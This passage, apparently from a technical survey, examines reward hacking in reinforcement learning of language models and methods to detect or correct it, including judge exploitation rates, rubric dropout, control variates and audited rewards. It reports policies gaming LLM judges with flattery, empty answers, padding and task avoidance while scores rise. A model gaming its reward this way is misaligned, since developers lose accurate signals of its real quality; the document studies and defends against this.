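The last column shows that a KL penalty can prevent a collapse during a run, though it might only delay one in longer training. Gradient regularization did better in all three settings. When the policy was trained without either method and exploited the language-model judge, its gradient grew larger at about the time accuracy fell, so developers might be able to use gradient size as a warning sign without needing the evaluator.

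But this warning could fail if the proxy has a flat maximum in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of no proxy that has one. The verifier in the previous section that accepted any answer containing "python" seems to have one, because the policy gradient is close to zero once nearly every answer contains the word. A penalty on steep gradients would not move the policy away from that maximum, though it might have made it harder to reach.

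### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Another approach assumes that the developer knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the evaluator on the starting policy's outputs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function with a given correlation ρ and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They rescale the proxy's reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policy's outputs. If A is the trained policy's average reward on this scale, the worst-case improvement in the evaluator's reward, measured in its standard deviations, is

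ρA − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − A²)

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. For single responses, it is the sum of π(y)²/π_start(y) over all responses, minus 1. (For tasks with several steps, the formula compares how often the policies visit each combination of situation and action.)

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses common. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives good answers has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a χ² of 9. For a policy that always gives flattering answers, the figures are 6.9 and 999. If the developer knows that ρ is 0.95, the policy with the best worst case gives good answers 98% of the time and flattering ones 2% of the time. Its evaluator reward is 0.96, almost twice the best result with any KL penalty.

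However, this depends on an accurate value of ρ. Flattering answers are so rare at the start that a random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none. A developer whose sample contained none would measure a correlation of exactly 1. The restraint would then disappear from the formula, and the best policy would always flatter.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in five tasks, including simulated traffic control and a language-model task. ORPO is an earlier method that penalises the square root of χ². Their policies had better worst-case rewards and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are partly expected, since their method optimises for them. In the language-model task, a reward ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy.

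The method also requires the starting policy to cover everything the trained policy might do. In situations the starting policy never reaches, the known correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward might be. In practice, a separate network must estimate how much more likely the trained policy is than the starting policy to reach each situation, and training this network more thoroughly also made ORPO more robust. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose ρ, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

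### Why these restraints cannot work in every case

No restraint that uses only the policy and a pass/fail verifier can always make wrong answers less likely without doing the same to correct ones. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and one of them is wrong. A good restraint would make only the wrong answer less likely, but the training record is the same whichever answer that is, so no single restraint works in both cases.

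Moya and colleagues prove in general that no rule based only on the training record can guarantee, in every possible case, fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. They apply this result to regularization. Assumptions about the evaluator can rule out some cases. Gradient regularization relies on similar responses having similar true rewards, and robust training relies on a known correlation. When a developer can't justify such an assumption, the guarantee requires more information about which accepted answers are correct.

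## Experiments with a cheap judge in training and stronger judges in testing

Developers can get some of this information by keeping a stronger judge out of training and having it regrade the policy's answers at regular checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in four main runs of their 7-billion-parameter policy, pairing each domain (medicine and science) with each training judge (GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel of three frontier models graded the same answers to 300 test questions.

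Suppose a question's rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If the training judge credits the first and third, the reward is 7/10 = 0.7. If the panel credits only the first, the reward is 5/10 = 0.5. Both rewards use the same answer, criteria and weights, so the difference of 0.2 comes entirely from the judges' verdicts.

### The exploitation rate

Two judges can disagree before training starts, so Mahmoud and colleagues also measured whether the policy's latest gains were real. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the newly credited criteria weigh 10 in total and all three models reject criteria weighing 4, the rate is 40%.

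The table also shows how each training judge compared with the panel's majority vote before training.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel | Criteria wrongly credited | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | stayed at 15–21% |
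| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | stayed at 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close. The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on GPT-4o-mini's medical scores, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

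The rate can rise even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate goes from 39% to 65% only because the policy is making fewer real gains. The panel's reward stopped rising in the medical run, so fewer real gains probably explain part of the increase.

The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a public benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting score. It lost 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

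### Checks against known answers

All of these evaluators are language models, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used math word problems with known answers. Two small policies trained against judges that saw their solutions but not the correct answers. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In one combination, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points and the smaller one had no clear gain.

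Judges that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training later accepted fewer wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). This agrees with the results for GPT-OSS-120B. The same divergence occurs in code. In Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the pass rate on incomplete tests reached 86%, while the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

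A judge with higher average accuracy can be easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. They first fine-tuned the policy to occasionally give one of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a single opening bracket. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the bracket as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

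Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of empty answer the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy wrote each kind by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of their main runs in which exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind exploited in only six of those runs.

### Three kinds of judging error

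Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups:

- Partial credit, 36.0%: the criterion asks for several things and the answer contains only some of them. For example, it names a side effect but does not explain what to do about it.
- Unstated content, 34.6%: the judge credits a claim that the answer only implies, or accepts a recommendation without the required reason.
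- Loose matching, 29.4%: the judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between domains or during training. The policy seems to have learned to trigger mistakes the judge was already making, which would make these errors systematic rather than random. If so, a developer could learn a lot about the likely errors by checking a sample of verdicts before training. However, the error types are broad, so a policy could switch from one trick to another within the same type without changing the mix.

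### A stopping signal that needs no panel

A panel is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubrics:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric present.
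3. Compute the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean the policy is just as likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Apart from its sign, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with the rubric and without it.

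The method relies on the policy's answers scoring much higher on the rubric when the policy is given the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Without the rubric, the policy's answers never scored above 0.38.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise early and then level off will usually correlate well, so the timing of their peaks is a harder test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

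This signal can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble ones written to satisfy that rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent exploitation by changing the reward. At each training step, their program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The idea is that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary, earns a reward only some of the time.

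GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training for Qwen3 policies of three sizes. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, marked answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, the gold score of the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

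The table shows the average gold score in percent between steps 400 and 600, by the share of criteria removed.

| Policy | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the second run scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science policy are harder to attribute to chance, and they persisted when training continued for two full passes through the data.

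Dropout had less effect on the best score during a run, changing it by at most 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science for the 8B policies. It therefore mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

It is not clear why dropout helps. Yang and colleagues show that dropping each criterion independently with probability f multiplies every answer's average advantage by 1 − f before GRPO rescales it. The average update at that stage therefore keeps its direction, including any bias from the judge's errors.

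Dropout adds noise, and it adds more to answers that depend on a single criterion. For example, one answer might beat its group's average by 1 point of weighted score through a single criterion, and another might do so through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The noise may slow the learning of narrow shortcuts, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

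Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so a second version of the method drops similar criteria together. If three criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three 12.5% of the time, while joint dropout does so 50% of the time. Joint dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, but it scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair of runs for the 4B medical policy.

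### Can a fixed bias make the scores diverge?

Yang and colleagues treat a training score that rises while the gold score falls as evidence of exploitation. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it cannot make the two curves diverge.

This is true if "fixed" means the same error on every answer. But judges' biases usually depend on the answer. A judge can apply the same unfair rule throughout training, and its average error will still change if the policy's answers change.

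Suppose long answers deserve a score of 0.6 and short ones 0.5. The training judge gives these scores, but the gold judge subtracts 0.3 from the score of every long answer. If training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, the training judge's average score rises from 0.51 to 0.59, while the gold judge's falls from 0.48 to 0.32. The two averages diverge even though the answers have improved and neither judge has changed.

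An experiment confirms that a fixed scoring rule can make two scores diverge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a constant bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They tested four features on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The scores began to diverge between step 68 and step 478, depending on the setting.

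The other two settings showed no divergence, possibly because the policy rarely produced the feature. But training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

In that experiment the bias was in the training judge, and the policy was exploiting it. A false alarm like the one in the example requires a bias in the gold judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a false alarm if the gold judge's errors change as the answers do. Their other evidence makes real damage likely, at least in science. Late in training without dropout, every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

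### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% without it.

The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

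| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Trained policy | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight goes to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% goes to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Even a judge that applied these criteria perfectly would have rewarded much of the extra text.

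The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to count false claims and penalise padding. An answer with 1 false claim out of 10 would get about 5 for correctness, and one with 3 out of 30 would get about 3, even though their error rates are the same. Someone who needs a thorough answer might prefer the longer one. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes, training lowered the overall rating by only 0.24 points.

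### What a stronger judge can stand for

On about 3,200 verdicts per domain, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same as the panel, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when GPT-OSS-120B and a panel model disagree about an ordinary answer, the experts are about equally likely to agree with either one.

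Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. That is reasonable if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, but the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than individual members' verdicts did. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been correct.

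The panel still has an advantage, because training did not favour answers that exploit its mistakes. Even when no model is trained on a judge's scores, the judge's agreement with humans on one set of answers may not carry over to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to 80% agreement with human labels on a small set of software projects agreed with only 51.9% of the labels on the full set.

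A judge kept out of training can still miss exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge, and smaller judges learned from its scores and reasoning. A policy trained against one of these smaller judges earned high scores from both that judge and the gold judge while avoiding the tasks it was given. The two sets of scores rose together, so a test for divergence would not have detected the problem. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

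Treating a stronger model's score as the true objective is therefore a mistake. Choosing an evaluator means choosing its instructions as well as the model. Training the medical policy with GPT-OSS-120B raised its scores from the panel with the rubric but lowered its scores from the same models without it. Fully optimizing for either score would not settle which kind of answer patients need. Wahi (2026) recommends in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures.

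Conclusions are safer when they hold under several evaluators. Training with GPT-OSS-120B gave better results than training with GPT-4o-mini on the panel with its rubrics, on HealthBench and with the judges that had no rubric. When judges scored without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science after training with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 after training with GPT-4o-mini.

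## Using the evaluator to correct the proxy's gradient

The strong judges in those experiments measured the damage but did not influence training. A developer can instead put some of the evaluator's information into the updates while still using the proxy for most of the computation. Engineers do this with computer simulations, where one run of a detailed model can take days. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the general approach, in which a fast model saves time and regularly running the detailed model keeps the result accurate, even if nobody knows how accurate the fast model is.

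The choice of method depends on what the evaluator can supply. Some methods occasionally need its gradient, while others need only its scores or a few trusted examples.

### Occasional gradients from the evaluator

ProxyProx, an update rule from Woodworth and colleagues, needs one noisy evaluator gradient g per update. From the current point θₖ, it approximately minimises the sum of the proxy's loss f̂(θ), the bias correction ⟨g − ∇f̂(θₖ), θ − θₖ⟩ and the step penalty ‖θ − θₖ‖²/(2η). The correction makes the gradient of the proxy's loss at θₖ equal to g, and the penalty keeps the next point close to θₖ, where the corrected loss is most reliable.

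Take the earlier example in which the evaluator's loss is x²/2 and the proxy's is (x − 1)²/2. At xₖ their slopes are xₖ and xₖ − 1, so the correction adds a slope of 1 everywhere. The sum is lowest where its own slope is zero:

(x − 1) + 1 + (x − xₖ)/η = 0, which gives x = xₖ/(1 + η)

With η = 4, each update divides x by 5. The table compares this update with its uncorrected version and with ordinary gradient descent on the evaluator's loss at the same step size.

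| Updates | Corrected proxy | Uncorrected proxy | Gradient descent on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −24 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 1.056 | −216 |

The corrected updates approach 0, the evaluator's minimum, and the uncorrected ones approach 1. Gradient descent diverges because it does not use the curvature and its step is too long.

The corrected updates can settle only where the evaluator's gradient is zero. At θ = θₖ, the correction cancels the proxy's gradient and the penalty's gradient is zero, which leaves g, the evaluator's gradient. This holds for any proxy, wherever its minimum is.

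Whether training converges depends on the proxy's curvature. Woodworth and colleagues assume that the gradient of the difference f − f̂ changes by at most δ × d when the parameters move a distance d, and their proofs require a step size η of at most 1/(4δ). In the example, f − f̂ is a straight line, so δ is zero and any step size works. Suppose the proxy's loss were instead 0.1(x − 1)², which has the same minimum but a fifth of the curvature. Then δ is 0.8, and an update with η = 4 multiplies x by −1.22, so training diverges. With η ≈ 0.31, the largest value the proofs allow, each update multiplies x by 0.71 and training converges.

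Similar curvature can be much easier to get than similar minima. In linear regression with squared error, the labels affect only the part of the loss that is linear in the parameters. A proxy with the right inputs therefore has exactly the right curvature, even if all its labels are wrong. The same is true of logistic regression. Woodworth and colleagues point out that developers can build such proxies without any labels.

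For convex losses, the number of evaluator gradients needed to bring the excess loss down to ε is at most proportional to

δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²

where B is the starting distance from the minimum and σ² is the variance of the evaluator's gradients. Ordinary gradient descent has L, the evaluator's own smoothness constant, in place of δ. If δ is a hundredth of L, the first term shrinks by a factor of 100 but the second stays the same. A proxy used in this way therefore saves little when noise is the main obstacle.

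In the earlier ripple example, where the proxy's scores are almost perfect, δ is a million, so the largest permitted step is 0.00000025.

### Many cheap steps for each evaluator gradient

Chayti and Karimireddy (2022), in *Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information*, use the same correction without a minimisation at each update, and their proofs also cover losses that are not convex. At the start of a round, the program computes both gradients at the current point x. It then takes K steps with the proxy's gradient and adds the same correction to each:

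y ← y − η(∇f̂(y) + ∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x))

This equals the evaluator's gradient when y = x. Its error is at most δ times the distance from x to y, so the bias can grow during a round and returns to zero when the next one starts.

They compare this with a naive method that takes one step with the evaluator's gradient and K − 1 steps with the proxy's. In the quadratic example, with η = ½, K = 4 and a starting point of 8, the naive method reaches 1.375 after one round and 0.961 after two, then settles at 0.933. This is only 7% of the way from the proxy's minimum to the evaluator's, even though a quarter of the steps use the exact evaluator gradient. The corrected method reaches 0.5 after one round and 0.031 after two.

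If the gradients are noisy, the program can keep a running average of the measured difference ∇f − ∇f̂. Computing both gradients on the same examples also helps, because much of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

### Trust regions

A *trust-region method* searches for the best point within a set distance of the current one. With a cheap model, it first adjusts the proxy to match the evaluator's value and slope at the centre x₀:

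f̂(x) + [f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)] + ⟨∇f(x₀) − ∇f̂(x₀), x − x₀⟩

After minimising this function inside the region, the program uses the evaluator to score the proposed point, then divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. If the corrected proxy predicts that the loss will fall by 2 and it falls by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, so the program accepts the step and may enlarge the region. If the loss falls by only 0.02, the ratio is 0.01, so the program rejects the step and shrinks the region.

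Checking the evaluator's score limits harm but does not show which way to move. Suppose a developer used the uncorrected proxy from the quadratic example and accepted only steps that lowered the evaluator's loss. Training from x = 4 would still stop at 1, where the proxy's gradient is zero. From any point between 0 and 1, every step based on the proxy's gradient would be towards 1 and would be rejected.

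Ha and Mueller (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling*, deal with this problem without using gradients. Their program keeps a running measure of each low-fidelity simulation's usefulness, raising it when the simulation's proposal improves the evaluator's score and lowering it otherwise. If every simulation falls below a threshold, the program relies mainly on a local model built from the evaluator's own scores. As the search region shrinks, the improvements become small and hard to distinguish from noise, so halving the region's radius requires about 16 times as many samples.

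A proxy can also stop being worth the computation near the evaluator's optimum. *BISTRO* (Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the corrected proxy only for the first part of a run. When a step fails to improve the evaluator's estimated loss, the method drops the trust region and switches to ordinary gradient steps. Dixon and colleagues argue that the proxy's curvature is informative far from the solution but rarely near it, where a simple quadratic fit to the evaluator can do better. Each trust-region step also requires many runs of the proxy.

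The proxy still helps reduce noise in the later phase. The program averages the evaluator's gradient over N random cases, subtracts the proxy's average over the same cases, and adds the proxy's average over a larger number of fresh cases. The two proxy averages have the same expected value, so they add no bias. Statisticians call this correction a *control variate*. On test problems that included planning a space shuttle's re-entry, *BISTRO* needed up to 29 times less computation than competing methods.

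### Random search guided by the proxy

If the evaluator supplies only scores, random search can still estimate its gradient. It picks a small random vector v, scores the system with parameters θ + v and θ − v, and moves θ towards the better of the two by an amount proportional to the difference in scores. The average movement follows the evaluator's gradient. But with a million parameters, a random direction is nearly at right angles to that gradient, so the estimate is extremely noisy.

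Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, draw more of these random shifts along the proxy's recent gradients. Let U be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions spanning those gradients. The average estimate is then, to second order,

β [ (α/n) ∇f + ((1 − α)/k) UUᵀ∇f ]

where β sets the overall scale, α is the share of the search spread over all directions, and UUᵀ∇f is the part of the evaluator's gradient that lies along the proxy's directions. With n = 1,000, k = 1 and their usual settings of α = ½ and β = 2, the estimate keeps that part at 1.001 times its true size and shrinks everything else to 0.001 times.

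Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this bias "safe" because the average estimate never points uphill on the evaluator's loss. The proxy determines which lines to search, and the evaluator's scores determine which way to move along each line, so even a proxy gradient with the wrong sign is useful. In the quadratic example, the proxy's gradient between 0 and 1 points away from the evaluator's minimum, but guided search would move towards it.

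The formula also explains why training goes through two phases. At first the evaluator's gradient has a large component along the proxy's directions, and the loss falls quickly. Once moving along these directions no longer reduces the loss, the remaining gradient is perpendicular to them and shrinks to a thousandth of its size in the average. Progress then depends on random search over all the parameters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this change in tests on quadratic losses with an artificial gradient bias.

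If the only aim is to minimise the error of a single estimate, it is best to search only along the proxy's direction, even when the proxy is poor. With n = 1,000, k = 1 and one pair of scores, the best α is 0 once the correlation between the proxy's direction and the evaluator's gradient exceeds 0.071, compared with about 0.03 for a typical random direction. But α = 0 rules out searching in any other direction, so training could stop wherever the two gradients are perpendicular. The correlation is also usually unknown, which is another reason to keep α at ½.

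Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update, which can turn a safe direction into an unsafe one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not determine whether this matters in practice.

### Repairing straight-through estimators

The same idea works for straight-through estimators, with their gradient as the guide. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* describes a method called FOGZO, which mixes the straight-through direction with a random one. It computes the loss after shifting the parameters each way along this mixed direction, then updates them according to the difference. This adds two forward passes to each update.

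In the route-planning example, the straight-through slope at p = 0.4 was −3 although p should rise. Shifting p by 0.2 each way gives p = 0.6, which selects the better landmark, whose bound is 2, and p = 0.2, which selects the other, whose bound is 1. The difference has the right sign, so p rises. With a shift of only 0.05, both points select the same landmark and the difference is zero. The shift must be large enough to cross a jump in the loss, but a larger shift blurs the loss more, which can move the minimum.

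FOGZO starts by shifting only along the straight-through direction and steadily adds randomness during training, because the estimator's errors tend to appear late. For the same number of updates, it raised the accuracy of several image classifiers by 1 to 8 percentage points over ordinary straight-through training. On a small digit network, it reached the same loss as random search with 796 times less computation.

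### Auditing a random sample of answers

For a language model, it is cheaper to score individual answers than to compare whole parameter settings. Suppose the proxy scores every answer the policy writes, and the evaluator also scores a random share q of them. For each answer y, training uses the reward

- r̂(y), if the evaluator did not score it
- r̂(y) + (r(y) − r̂(y))/q, if it did

Averaged over the random choice of answers to audit, this is

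r̂(y) + q × (r(y) − r̂(y))/q = r(y)

so the policy gradient computed from these rewards equals the evaluator's gradient on average, whatever the proxy's errors. For example, take q = 10% and an answer that the proxy scores at 0.9 and the evaluator at 0.4. Its reward is 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 with one. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−4.1) = 0.4.

The cost of removing the bias is extra noise. For a given answer, the standard deviation of the corrected reward is

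|r̂(y) − r(y)| × √((1 − q)/q)

This is 3 times the disagreement when q is 10% and about 10 times when q is 1%. If the two models agree exactly, the audits add no noise. A constant disagreement would add noise without affecting the average gradient, so the developer should estimate it from earlier audits and subtract it. If the remaining disagreement is larger than the rewards, training on the audited answers alone would be less noisy.

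The corrected gradient is unbiased, but its errors on rare tricks can take many updates to average out. In the earlier three-answer example, 0.1% of answers were flattering but bad, with a proxy reward of 2 and an evaluator reward of −1. With q = 10%, such an answer gets a reward of 2 without an audit and 2 − 30 = −28 with one. A batch of 1,000 answers contains about one flattering answer, so most batches reinforce flattery slightly, and about one in ten contains a large correction. If flattery becomes more common, the audits find it more often.

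These large corrections must reach the policy in full. If the developer stabilises training by limiting rewards to a minimum of −5, the average reward for flattery becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1.3, and training reinforces flattery again.

Each answer can have its own audit probability. The average stays correct as long as the program divides by that probability and no probability is zero. A developer can therefore audit suspicious answers more often, but must still audit some that look normal.

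### Published versions

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply a control variate to GRPO. For n prompts, a trusted reward and the proxy score the same answers. For N other prompts, only the proxy does. The unbiased gradient is

g_trusted(n) + λ[ĝ(N) − ĝ(n)]

where the brackets contain the difference between the proxy's gradients on the two sets of prompts. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so mixing the two rewards first and normalising afterwards would not give this gradient. Frankel and colleagues normalise each reward separately and then combine the gradients.

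More proxy scores cannot remove all the noise. If the trusted and proxy gradients have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the variance is at least 1 − ρ² times the variance from the n trusted prompts alone. At best, 100 trusted prompts with a proxy give the same variance as about 526 without one when ρ = 0.9, and about 133 when ρ = 0.5.

Frankel and colleagues therefore allow some bias by giving the trusted correction a weight a between 0 and 1, which leaves a bias of 1 − a times the proxy's. Suppose the squared proxy bias is 0.25 and the lowest possible variance of an unbiased estimate is 1. The best weight is then 0.2, which gives an expected squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for the best unbiased estimate. In their tests on language models with few human labels, this method did better than the unbiased ones.

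But minimizing the error in each update does not necessarily produce the best final policy, because noise averages out over many updates and bias does not. If a stayed at 0.2 in the quadratic example, training would stop at 0.8. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that a constant weight below 1 leaves an error floor, and describe a variant that removes it in the long run.

In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) train policies for simulated robots using a simulator that takes little compute. They run the policy a few times in the accurate environment, then repeat those runs in the low-compute simulator with the same starting positions and the same random numbers for choosing actions, which makes the two results more similar. They then estimate the low-compute simulator's average result from many further runs in it.

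Training provably approaches a stationary point of the accurate environment's reward, however wrong the simulator is. The proof requires smooth policies, bounded rewards, shrinking step sizes and some correlation between the two environments. The correlation can be positive or negative, because the variance depends on its square, ρ², and the program can subtract the proxy's signal instead of adding it. In one test, the method still worked when the simulator's reward was the exact negative of the real one.

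Their main tests each used 20 random seeds and a simulator whose physics differed from the accurate environment's. When the difference was mild to moderate and the simulator's data were not harmful, only their method consistently and significantly outperformed training on accurate data alone. Some competing methods occasionally reached higher rewards but failed much more badly when the simulator was misleading.

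Other work applies the same correction to different quantities. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) uses it to estimate the future reward of an action, and *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses it to train a critic. Ciosek and colleagues use it to remove the bias of their low-precision gradient predictions. They compute exact gradients on a small batch and predictions on both that batch and a larger one, then add β times the difference between the two average predictions to the average exact gradient. With 100 exact and 900 predicted examples, the best β is 0.9 if the predictions are perfect, and it falls towards zero as they get worse.

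### Restricting updates to trusted directions

Sometimes the developer has trusted examples but cannot consult the evaluator during training. In May 2026, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, proposed a method for this case:

1. Train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes.
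2. Break each change into separate directions, ordered by how much of the change they explain, and keep the top K.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along these K directions, and give the most important directions the most weight.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 24,379 mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours flat regions of the loss.

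| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

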